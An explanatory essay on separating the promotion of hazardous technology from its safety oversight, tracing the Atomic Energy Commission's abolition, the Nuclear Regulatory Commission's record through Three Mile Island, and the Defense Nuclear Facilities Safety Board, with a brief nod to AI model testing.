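# Separating promotion from safety oversight in government-run hazardous programs

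## What does it mean to separate promotion from safety oversight?

Separating promotion from safety oversight means having one organisation develop a hazardous technology and another judge whether the work is safe enough. The United States has done this twice with nuclear work. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made nuclear weapons, encouraged nuclear power and regulated its safety, and gave responsibility for civilian reactor safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (the Board) to oversee safety at the nuclear weapons plants, which the Department of Energy (DOE) had until then largely judged for itself. The same choice has come up with artificial intelligence, since the US government unit that tests advanced AI models sits inside the Commerce Department, whose job is to help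 American industry grow.

### The three terms

Promotion covers any government duty to develop, fund, produce or spread a technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 directed the AEC "to encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic ...". In January 1955, according to Walker's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (2000), the agency offered to help power companies willing to build reactors by doing research in its national laboratories, subsidizing the companies' own research, and lending them nuclear fuel without charge for seven years. Making weapons also counts as promotion. The AEC wasn't trying to win customers at Hanford, its plutonium works in Washington State, but it had to deliver plutonium, and that duty conflicts with stopping work for safety in much the same way.

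Safety oversight means setting safety standards, inspecting against them, and judging whether an activity is safe enough. When the AEC licensed private reactors, for example, a utility first submitted a safety analysis of the plant it wanted to build. It had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public, but it did not yet have to supply final technical data. The AEC's regulatory staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the analysis separately, and the commissioners decided whether to grant a construction permit. The committee's chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low "is a matter of competent judgment". Once the plant was built, the utility needed a further licence to load fuel and start up.

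Who judges reactor safety matters largely because safety can't simply be measured, as temperature can. Where the evidence is thin, experts have to decide how much assurance is reasonable, and an agency that badly wants the plant built may settle for less assurance than one with no stake in it.

Separation means giving promotion and safety oversight to different organisations with different heads, budgets and legal duties. The NRC took over the AEC's licensing work in January 1975 and had no duty to develop or promote anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) has described the change as "separating the regulator from the promoter". Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a treaty on civilian nuclear power plants, has since committed each member state to an "effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.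 Because the wording refers to functions, there is some room for argument about how far apart the organisations have to be.

### Three degrees of separation

The mildest form of separation is a separate office inside one agency. In 1961 the AEC moved its regulatory staff from its operating managers to a new director of regulation, who reported directly to the commissioners. DOE did something similar in 1989, when Secretary James Watkins set up an Office of Nuclear Safety that reported to the top of the department. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009), a history that the Library of Congress prepared for the Board, records that Watkins wanted safety matters to reach him "in a timely and unfiltered manner". This arrangement lets bad news reach the top without going through the production managers. But the same person or commission still oversees both production and safety,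 and has to weigh a missed production target against a safety objection.

Giving oversight to a separate agency under the same president moves that meeting point up to the White House. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees DOE in this way. In 1984 a federal court in Tennessee ruled that hazardous-waste law applied to Y-12, a DOE plant at Oak Ridge that made weapons components. The ruling in effect gave EPA authority over DOE's handling of hazardous waste. The Secretary of Energy cannot overrule the head of EPA, but the president can dismiss either of them.

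Promotion and oversight are most separate when oversight belongs to a separate agency whose members the president cannot freely dismiss. American laws of this type usually allow removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so the president cannot fire a commissioner mid-term over an unwelcome licensing decision. This was the standard way to build an independent commission in the United States for about ninety years. But on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that such protection is unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices.

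The ruling decided only that one commission's case, but its reasoning depends on the kind of power an agency uses, and many agencies use the same kind. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), advised Congress that the similar provisions protecting dozens of other boards now stand on "precarious legal footing". Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the commissions likely to lose their independence, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026). Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School was more cautious about the energy-market regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. He said the ruling did not explicitly end its members' protection, and the matter may wait until a president fires one of them and that person sues. For the NRC, it is safest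 not to count on this degree of separation surviving a court case.

The justices left open the possibility that an agency which "exercises no part of the executive power" might fall outside the rule, and they declined to say exactly where executive power ends. They said that an agency exercises it when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The NRC does this when it refuses a utility a licence. A body that only advises another part of the government arguably does not exercise executive power. If that reading holds up, Congress may be able to shield a safety body's members from dismissal only if the body has no power to give orders.

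### Regulators and advisory overseers

A safety body's powers are a separate matter from its independence of the promoter. A regulator is a body that can make binding decisions, such as refusing a licence, ordering a change or imposing a penalty. The nuclear safety convention likewise defines a "regulatory body" by its legal authority to grant licences and to regulate a plant from the choice of site through to decommissioning. The AEC could withhold, suspend or decline to renew a private reactor operator's licence, and the NRC inherited this power.

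An advisory overseer can investigate, make recommendations, and require an answer, but it cannot order changes. The Board, the main example in what follows, sends formal recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must answer them but need not accept them. Under the 1988 law, nothing the Board does or fails to do in reviewing a new facility may delay its construction.

The duty to answer matters because many advisers have lacked even that protection. In 1948 a twelve-person panel on safety and industrial health warned the AEC that its methods of disposing of contaminated waste, if continued for decades, would present "the gravest of problems". The AEC was free to ignore the warning, and the panel could do nothing more, even if it was right.

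Calling a safety body "independent" means little without specifying whom it is independent of and what it can do when they disagree, because organizational separation and binding power do not always go together. The Atomic Energy Commission's licensing staff worked within an agency that had binding powers over the nuclear industry but also promoted it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is outside the Department of Energy but has no binding powers. *Our Mission and History*, published by the Board, describes its task as advising a secretary who remains both "operator and regulator" of the weapons plants.

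### What independence rests on

In practice the independence of a safety body, whether regulator or adviser, rests on five supports.

1. Legal powers. These settle what happens when the promoter says no. The NRC can keep a reactor from starting. The Board cannot halt a building site, though it can hold hearings and subpoena documents and witnesses.

2. Appointments and removal. The president chooses the Board's five members, subject to Senate confirmation, for staggered five-year terms. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety and allows no more than three from one party. Dismissal is the obvious threat to such a body, but an empty seat can do similar damage. Where the law sets a quorum (a minimum number of members in office for formal decisions), a president who nominates nobody or a Senate that confirms nobody can bring the body to a stop.

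3. Budget, and the staff it pays for. Over the first fifteen years of the AEC's life, 70 percent of its spending went to weapons development, and on the weapons side it had too few technically qualified people to monitor and inspect its contractors. Congress authorised the Board to hire up to 100 staff of its own, so that it would not have to borrow DOE's.

4. Access to information. An overseer of secret plants knows only what it can get in to see. The 1988 law told DOE and its contractors to give the Board "ready access" to whatever facilities, people and information the Board considered necessary. As enacted, that wording left the Board, and not DOE, to judge what it needed.

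5. Freedom to publish. The Board has to give the public access to its findings and recommendations, and it reports to Congress at least once a year. For a body without the power to command, publication does some of the work that a licence does for a regulator, because a secretary who turns down its advice has to do so where Congress and the newspapers can see it.

A body can be strong on some of these supports and weak on others. An adviser with full access and freedom to publish may have more influence than a nominal regulator with no inspectors. But the supports also depend on each other. A body gains little from publishing if it cannot get into the building, or from subpoena power if it has no engineers to read the documents.

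### Private firms and the government's own plants

It also matters whom the safety body oversees. The 1954 law required licences for all commercial nuclear facilities but for none of the government's weapons plants, and two different safety systems then developed inside the AEC.

On the commercial side, the agency had to grant or refuse licences, which pushed it towards written standards that it could defend in public. It eventually issued these as binding regulations after public comment. Citizens could ask for hearings, and courts could review licensing decisions. A utility that broke the rules could lose its licence and the income from a very expensive plant.

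The weapons plants, by contrast, belonged to the government, which hired private companies to run them. AEC staff wrote safety requirements into the contracts as orders and directives, which they could change without telling the public. Offenhauer writes that contractors tended to treat these as "goals" to reach over time. The AEC could in theory cancel the contract of a company that ignored them, but it depended on those same companies for its warheads, so cancelling would have set back its own mission. A government can make a private firm it regulates bear the cost of a delay, but it bears that cost itself when it oversees its own program. The people who would have to order the delay are also often the people who promised the product.

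The 1974 split dealt mainly with private firms, giving reactor operators a regulator with no stake in their success. The weapons plants passed to a new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which was responsible for both production and safety, as the AEC had been. The 1988 Board was one answer to the problem that remained, of one agency holding both responsibilities. Government facilities were not entirely without outside regulation, since the NRC licensed some of them, though none that took part in weapons production, and EPA gained some authority over DOE's hazardous waste. The government's own program also continued past the bomb-building years. DOE's chief historian, Eric Boyle, quoted by the Department of Energy (2025), said that over two-thirds of the department's recent budgets went to the legacy of nuclear weapons, from managing the stockpile to environmental cleanup.

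### Who inherited what

The main dates are these, with those for 1974 to 1977 as Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, give them:

- 1946: Congress creates the AEC, which takes over the Army's wartime bomb complex the following January.
- 1954: A new Atomic Energy Act opens nuclear power to private companies. The AEC must now both encourage them and license them.
- 1974: President Gerald Ford signs the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October. The NRC and ERDA replace the AEC on 19 January 1975.
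- 1977: ERDA and two other agencies merge into DOE, which opens on 1 October.
- 1988: President Ronald Reagan signs the law creating the Board on 29 September. The Board starts work in October 1989.

The 1975 division was lopsided. Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, counted 6,320 AEC employees who went to ERDA and 1,970 who went to the NRC, so the side that built and promoted things was more than three times the size of the side that regulated. The AEC's duties passed down as follows:

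- Licensing and safety of civilian reactors: AEC → NRC
- Research and development of nuclear power: AEC → ERDA → DOE
- Production of nuclear weapons: AEC → ERDA → DOE
- Safety of the weapons plants: AEC → ERDA → DOE, with the Board as outside adviser since 1989

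## Why did Congress abolish the Atomic Energy Commission?

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 because many members no longer trusted an agency to judge the safety of reactors it was also trying to get built, and because they wanted one agency to run federal research on every source of energy. The distrust had been building since 1956. The plan for an energy research agency went from proposal to law in under sixteen months, and it largely explains why Congress acted when it did.

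### One agency with two duties

From the start, the AEC both developed atomic energy and controlled it. Buck traces this idea to the plan for international control of atomic energy that the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946. Under that plan, one body would have both developed the technology and policed it. The Soviet Union would not support the plan, but Congress set up the AEC on the same pattern. The government then owned every reactor, so the agency had no private industry to favour.

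The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 was meant to create a commercial nuclear power industry. Congress told the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to write regulations protecting the public from radiation, and gave it wide discretion over how to do so. Walker attributes the urgency mostly to fear of falling behind other countries, especially the Soviet Union, since nobody expected the United States to need nuclear electricity soon. Utilities held back because the first plants would cost far more to build and run than coal plants, and some of their suppliers were openly worried about accidents. The AEC was therefore trying to persuade reluctant companies to invest, while every safety requirement it added made investing less attractive. Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

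*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes a persistent effort to protect the public adequately without rules so strict or inflexible that they would hold the industry back. That is a reasonable aim for any regulator, but the AEC would be judged a failure if no reactors appeared, while a weak safety rule might do no visible harm for decades.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pushed hard in the same direction. It had eighteen members, nine from each chamber, and was the only joint committee that could consider legislation and recommend it to Congress. All atomic energy bills went to it, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of its activities. Walker (1992) in *Containing the Atom* quotes two observers of the early postwar years who wrote that on atomic matters "the Joint Committee *was* Congress". The committee's Democratic majority thought private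 industry was moving too slowly. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore introduced a bill that would have required the AEC itself to build six pilot plants, each of a different design. The bill failed narrowly, but the threat remained, and AEC leaders who wanted private companies to build the plants now had to show that the companies were making progress.

### The Fermi reactor permit

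The first test came in January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor was later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. A fast breeder makes more plutonium than it consumes, and engineers had much less experience with breeders than with ordinary water-cooled reactors. The application was also the first under the AEC's program of subsidies for private plants.

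The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the commissioners privately that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. They doubted the company could settle the open questions on its own schedule, and they urged the agency to experiment more with breeders first.

The advisers' doubts came out by accident. In June 1956 the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee needled AEC chairman Lewis Strauss about industry's slow progress. Strauss answered that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend. The AEC had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed what the advisers had concluded. The Joint Committee asked for their report but refused the AEC's condition that members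 keep it confidential. The AEC refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan on any terms.

The AEC's regulatory staff was more optimistic than the advisers because the company had promised to run tests on the points the advisers had raised. On 2 August the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against, and added the word "conditional" to it. Commissioner Harold Vance said the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied on safety, but waiting "might delay a very important program". He thought the chances were very good that the company would resolve the questions in time.

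Vance's position was defensible. The company still needed a second licence before it could load fuel, so the commissioners were risking the investors' money first and the public's safety only later. But refusing that second licence becomes much harder once a plant has been built and paid for. Labour unions challenged the permit in court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In October 1966, with the reactor running, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. The accident doesn't settle who was right in 1956, since the advisers had asked for more evidence and had not predicted any particular failure.

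Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, had its staff study whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against it for the time being, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson settled for amendments that made licensing more open. They gave the advisory committee a basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked the amendments but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the act, the government insured reactor owners against the cost of a large accident.

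### The accident study that stayed in the files

Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, and the Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover. Walker says Anderson picked the $500 million figure "rather arbitrarily". Yet in March 1957 scientists at Brookhaven, one of the AEC's own laboratories, had estimated the consequences of a very large release from a reactor thirty miles from a big city. Their worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

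In 1964, with the insurance law due to expire in three years, the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the 1957 study. Some people at the agency hoped that better knowledge would lower the estimates. But manufacturers were now selling reactors several times larger than the one in the original study, containing far more radioactive material, and the estimates rose. The new worst case was about 45,000 deaths and a contaminated area that could be as large as Pennsylvania.

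These figures described an extreme accident in which the safety systems and containment building failed and the weather carried the release towards people. The staff wanted to publish them alongside a calculation showing how unlikely such an accident was, but too few power reactors had run, and for too short a time, to produce a convincing one. So the AEC never finished the report for publication. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that major accidents now looked even less likely than in 1957, though their consequences could be greater. He did not give the new figures. Congress extended the insurance law that year for another decade.

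The AEC did not release the working papers until 1973, under threat of a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. It had withheld the best available estimate of how bad an accident could be while asking Congress to renew a subsidy whose size depended on that severity. There was a case for not publishing such a frightening estimate without a probability, and a regulator that did not also promote nuclear power might have hesitated too. By the time the papers came out, critics could quote the agency's own files to show that it hid bad news about safety.

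### Gofman, Tamplin and the radiation limit

The third dispute was over how much radiation the public could safely receive. Since January 1961, the AEC's regulations had allowed an average of 0.17 rem a year across a large population, somewhat more than people receive from natural sources. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for biological harm.) The agency had taken the figure from two expert bodies, neither of which claimed that any dose was certainly harmless.

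The AEC paid John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin to study the effects of radiation on health at Livermore, one of its weapons laboratories, in California. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from bomb tests had killed some 400,000 infants and unborn children. Tamplin checked the claim and concluded that the true number was perhaps 4,000 at most. AEC officials welcomed the rebuttal but urged him to leave his own estimate out of the version for general readers and publish it separately in a technical journal, which he refused to do.

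That October he and Gofman calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted 0.17 rem a year, there would be about 17,000 extra cases of cancer annually, a figure they later raised to 32,000. They called for a limit at least ten times lower. The AEC replied that nuclear plants released only a small fraction of what the rules allowed, and that the whole population could never receive the maximum dose. Both points were true, but they made it harder to defend the existing limit, because an industry already so far below it would have spent little to meet a stricter one.

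Livermore cut back Tamplin's research group severely, and Gofman left the laboratory in 1973 after the AEC stopped funding his cancer work. They called this retaliation, which the agency denied. Their technical criticism held up fairly well. In June 1971 the AEC proposed design targets that would limit doses to people living near new plants to around one hundredth of the existing limit for individuals. A National Academy of Sciences committee reported in 1972 that the 0.17 rem guideline was higher than necessary. Its best estimate was that exposing everyone to that dose would cause about 6,000 cancer deaths a year, a significant number though well below Gofman and Tamplin's figures.

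The AEC thus moved to a stricter standard within two years of the challenge, but its researchers and the public also saw two of the people who had argued for one lose their funding. It's hard to tell from the outside whether scientific judgment or irritation drove the cuts. An agency that both sets a safety limit and pays the scientists who test it will be suspected of punishing critics even when it behaves well.

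### The emergency cooling hearings

The last episode did the AEC the most damage, because the doubters worked on its own reactor safety program. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps giving off heat. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, pumps have to force in emergency water within minutes or the fuel may melt. In the 1950s regulators counted on the containment building to hold whatever escaped from a melted core. By the mid-1960s reactors were so large that a molten core might break through the containment, so safety depended much more on the emergency cooling working the first time.

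Engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor in late 1970 and early 1971. The model had an electrically heated core in a vessel about nine inches across. The engineers drained the water through a simulated pipe break and injected emergency water. In test after test, steam pushed the emergency water out through the same break, and little or none of it reached the core. The AEC correctly said that such a small model, with a single cooling loop, did not behave like a full-sized plant. But the computer programs that manufacturers relied on had not predicted the result, and there was no test on a realistic scale to compare it with.

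In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling without asking for public comment. Opponents of individual plants challenged the rules in one licensing hearing after another, so the agency held a single national hearing from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists led the case for about sixty citizen groups. Two of its members, Daniel Ford and the physicist Henry Kendall, questioned witnesses for weeks. The hearing transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages.

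Testimony revealed that many of the government's own specialists had reservations about emergency cooling systems. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned before the interim rules came out that nobody understood the systems well enough to be sure they would work. Researchers at Oak Ridge and in Idaho had similar doubts. Most of their funding came from the AEC's reactor development division, whose director, Milton Shaw, focused mainly on the breeder reactor and considered water-cooled reactors largely proven. Oak Ridge had lost funding for some of its cooling research, and Idaho engineers said that Shaw's division had restricted what they could report. The AEC moved Rosen out of his post as head of a technical branch. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, later recalled Holifield telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might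 be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg left the laboratory at the end of 1973.

The final rule came out in the last days of that year. It lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius), limited how far the tubes could corrode, and required manufacturers to use specific cautious assumptions in their calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the rule was too weak, while manufacturers had wanted a looser one. In 1978, Idaho engineers began larger tests with real nuclear fuel. The temperatures they recorded were lower than the prescribed methods predicted, so the AEC's confidence in the equipment was probably justified. But its officials had no good way of knowing that in 1971, and they had discouraged some of the people trying to find out.

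### Reforms from inside

The AEC tried to separate promotion from safety oversight internally. As a first step, it gave the regulatory staff their own director in 1961, but he reported to commissioners who spent most of their time on weapons and development. Safety research also stayed with the developers, so a reviewer who wanted an experiment had to ask the division building reactors to pay for it.

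James Schlesinger, an economist who became chairman in August 1971, distanced the AEC from the nuclear industry. A few weeks before he took over, a federal appeals court had ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC was not taking its duties under the new environmental law seriously. The industry hoped he would appeal, but he accepted the ruling even though it meant delays for dozens of plants. In October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political and commercial battles. He also added licensing staff, and in 1972 the agency merged seven regulatory divisions into three.

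Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, succeeded James Schlesinger as chair in early 1973. That May she moved safety research out of Milton Shaw's reactor development division and into a separate office. Shaw resigned soon afterwards. Reactor developers could no longer decide which safety questions to study, but the new office was still part of the agency's development side.

Spending on regulation rose after the change of attitude. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report that accompanied the Senate's version of the bill, shows that regulation received $9 million in 1969, or 3.8 percent of what the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors. By 1974 it received $54 million, or 14 percent. Over the same years, the number of nuclear plants running, under construction or planned rose from 104 to 247, so spending on regulation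 per plant rose from roughly $87,000 to $219,000, before allowing for inflation. The committee still called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". That was fair compared with the resources of the development side, but the division was growing quickly while it was still part of the AEC.

The AEC might have survived if the only complaint had been that it neglected safety. But no internal reform could answer the objection that the same commissioners would decide whenever promoting nuclear power conflicted with regulating its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) account of its origins, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that different agencies should handle the two duties. Supporters wanted this partly because a safety approval is less useful to a utility when half the public thinks the agency granting it favors the utility. The NRC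 also quotes an unnamed congressman of the period who described the AEC as "falling apart".

### How the Energy Reorganization Act passed

The law that abolished the AEC grew out of a plan to reorganize the government. In 1971 President Richard Nixon proposed merging seven departments into four, one of them a Department of Natural Resources. The new department would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research and development, but the AEC would otherwise have continued as before, including its licensing work. The bill died in a Senate committee after hearings.

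Nixon proposed a different plan on 29 June 1973. A new energy research agency, ERDA, would take over the AEC's laboratories and production plants, along with research on coal and other fuels, and a separate Nuclear Energy Commission would take over licensing. The Arab oil embargo began that October. On 7 November, Nixon asked Congress on national television to consider the research agency separately from his more contentious plan for a natural resources department, and his aides put the nuclear commission in the same bill as the research agency. Holifield, who had championed the AEC for years on the Joint Committee, sponsored the bill in the House.

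The Senate committee substantially changed the regulatory half of the bill. Under the administration's draft, the AEC's commissioners would have stayed on under a new name without the Senate confirming them again. The regulatory division would have remained intact, and safety research would have been left to ERDA. Environmental and citizen groups told the committee that they wanted a stronger regulator and feared ERDA would favour nuclear power over other sources. Senators called Ray and her colleagues back in March 1974 to respond to the groups.

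The committee then rewrote the bill to require Senate confirmation for every member of the new commission. It also gave the commission a research office and put reactor safety, the protection of nuclear material and safety research under three directors of equal rank. A recent internal AEC study had found the protection of bomb-usable material in private hands "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft, and attributed this partly to the greater attention given to reactor safety. The committee approved the bill by ten votes to none on 29 May.

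House and Senate negotiators agreed on a final text on 8 October, printed in the House of Representatives' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). In section 2, Congress declared it "in the public interest" to separate licensing and related regulation from the AEC's other functions. It abolished the AEC in a single sentence of section 104 and transferred to ERDA everything not assigned elsewhere, including the weapons plants. The final version kept the research office. When the White House asked the agencies whether Gerald Ford, president since August, should sign the bill, the AEC itself recommended approval. Ford signed it on 11 October.

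### Safety or energy?

Ford's officials put energy first among the reasons for the law. The budget office's memo in *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the White House file prepared for the signing, listed three purposes. The first was to bring scattered energy research together. The second was to separate promotion from safety, "a reform long sought by many groups", and the third was to create a council to coordinate energy policy. The government had also announced a five-year, $10 billion energy research program and wanted an agency to run it.

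Nixon proposed splitting the commission in June 1973, more than three months before the oil embargo, so the oil shock cannot have caused the proposal. Improving energy research did not require splitting off the regulators either, since the 1971 plan would have reorganised the research and left licensing where it was. The Calvert Cliffs ruling and the cooling hearings are the most likely reasons for the change between the two plans.

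A research agency under one administrator, responsible for coal and solar power as well as uranium, would also have been an odd place for a body that holds public hearings and rules on licences. The reorganisation of research was a convenient time for the government to move the regulators out.

Historians who have studied the breakup most closely attribute it to several causes. Wellock and Boyle wrote the first detailed account of the Act's passage, and Boyle, in remarks published by the Department of Energy, spoke of "the various factors involved" without ranking them. In *Engineer Memoirs*, an Army officer who worked at the AEC at the time recalls one push to broaden the agency's work into other kinds of energy and another to separate regulation from development. He admits that he still isn't sure he fully understands the story.

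Judging by the bills, the energy crisis probably determined when Congress abolished the AEC, and the long dispute over safety determined what kind of regulator replaced it. Without the embargo, the split might have had to wait years for Nixon's larger reorganisation. Congress might well have accepted the administration's draft, which changed little more than the regulator's name, if safety had not been in dispute. The new research agency was certainly less new than its name suggested, since about 90 percent of its planned first-year budget, $3.8 billion out of $4.2 billion, was transferred from the AEC.

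### The case for keeping them together

The AEC's defenders had a serious argument for combining development with safety oversight, and it predated the agency. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, had helped write the 1946 report behind the American plan for international control of atomic energy. The report argued that a force of inspectors with no other work would fail, because able scientists would not want the job and inspectors who built nothing would soon know less than the people they were inspecting. An agency that did the research itself would know where the dangers lay. The Joint Committee's staff made a similar point about recruitment after the Fermi dispute, and it was a strong point in the 1950s, when few people outside the AEC and its contractors understood reactors.

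Some supporters of nuclear power still regret the AEC's abolition. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, describes the AEC as "a focused agency" responsible for nuclear research, development and regulation together, and notes that the government has repeatedly reorganised the research side since.

The emergency cooling dispute is the hardest case for this view to explain. The AEC had the experts its defenders valued, in Idaho, at Oak Ridge and on its regulatory staff, and many of them were worried. Working in the same agency as the developers did not get their concerns to the commissioners any sooner, because the developers controlled much of their funding and some of their reports. The defenders were right that a regulator needs people who know the technology from the inside, but it must also be able to commission its own experiments, which the AEC's regulators could not do.

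The Senate committee addressed the regulator's need for technical knowledge in the bill. It called the AEC's employees the greatest concentration of scientific and engineering "brainpower" in the federal government, and insisted that the separation would be incomplete unless the new commission had its own researchers and full access to the laboratories of the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). It expected the regulator to receive most of the 54 people who managed the AEC's reactor safety research, while the laboratories where the experiments took place went to ERDA.

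## Did reactor safety improve under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission?

American reactors became safer under the NRC by almost every measure it has kept. Most of the improvement came after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which prompted both the regulator and the power companies to make many changes at once, so it is hard to say how much separating regulation from promotion in 1975 contributed. The NRC also had a serious failure in 2001, when it let a corroding reactor in Ohio run past the date it had set for inspections. Its inspector general concluded that it did so largely because of the cost to the owner.

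### What changed in January 1975

On its first day the NRC was mostly the AEC's regulatory staff under a new name. It kept the AEC's safety rules and continued reviewing pending licence applications. Its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner.

The main difference was in the agency's leadership. The NRC's commissioners made the final decisions on safety and were not responsible for developing nuclear power, so, as Walker writes, developmental priorities were less likely to override their judgment. They also had new duties, including checks on exports of nuclear material and stricter rules against theft and sabotage.

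The NRC's first emergency came in March 1975, two months after it opened, when a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lighted candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, because cables for supposedly separate backup systems ran close together. The plant dated from the AEC's time, so the fire is poor evidence of whether the NRC improved safety.

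A better early test was the NRC's handling of the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the AEC had commissioned in 1972 from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. He tried to estimate the probability of a severe accident, a figure the AEC had lacked when it shelved its accident study in 1965. The NRC published the final version in October 1975, with a summary concluding that nuclear power was a very small risk compared with fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics inside and outside the agency objected that the data did not support the comparison, and in January 1979 the commissioners withdrew their full endorsement of the summary. This public retreat from a reassuring estimate was the kind of behaviour supporters of the split had hoped for, after the AEC had kept an alarming estimate in its files for eight years.

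### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water poured out of the reactor. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and nearly shut off the emergency flow. By the time they understood the problem, about half the core had melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactive material escaped. According to one estimate, 14 or 15 of the reactor's 66 million curies of iodine-131 were released.

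The AEC and the NRC had both assumed that a reactor was most likely to lose its coolant through a break in a large pipe. The emergency cooling hearings of 1972 and 1973 were about that kind of accident. At Three Mile Island, however, a small mechanical fault became a serious accident because operators switched off equipment that was working.

The same accident had nearly happened in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. As water escaped, steam formed in the system and pushed up the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that operators watched to judge how full the reactor was. They cut back the emergency water, as the crew at Three Mile Island later would. But Davis-Besse was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the operators found the open valve after about twenty minutes.

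After the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, urged his company in early 1978 to tell its customers not to shut off emergency water too soon, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months trying to interest his superiors in problems at Davis-Besse, then took his concerns to two commissioners six days before the accident. The NRC knew about the 1977 event but had no office responsible for checking whether a problem at one plant could recur at another.

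Two inquiries then examined the NRC. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and the NRC hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, to lead its own investigation. Devanney's *TMI Lessons* quotes the main verdict of each. Kemeny's commission called for fundamental changes in the NRC's organisation, practices and, "above all", attitudes. It called for the same changes in the industry, to the extent that the companies it had studied were typical. Rogovin warned that unless the industry and its regulation changed, "it could happen again".

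The Kemeny Commission thought that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived in the NRC, four years after Congress removed the duty to promote. This was to be expected, since the NRC had kept the AEC's staff. But many of the commission's specific complaints had little to do with promotion. Time's news article *Energy* reports that the commission found the operators' training had met the NRC's standards, but that the standards were "shallow". A regulator concerned only with safety can still set a poor training standard if it focuses mainly on equipment.

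Both inquiries recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commission but in 1980 gave its chairman more authority over the staff and during emergencies.

### What the NRC and the industry changed

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences after the accident. It began allowing new plants to load fuel and test at low power in February 1980, and issued its next full-power licence that August. Its main changes, most of which Walker describes, were these:

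- Operators had to meet new requirements for training, testing and licensing, and the NRC set rules for their shifts and overtime. It also pressed plants to train crews on simulators and to review the layout of their control rooms.
- At least two NRC inspectors were now to work full time at each plant site.
- A new Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data collected reports of faults from all plants and looked for patterns, the job nobody had done with the 1977 event.
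- Researchers studied small leaks and minor faults that could grow into serious accidents.
- Each plant needed a tested plan for evacuating people within ten miles.

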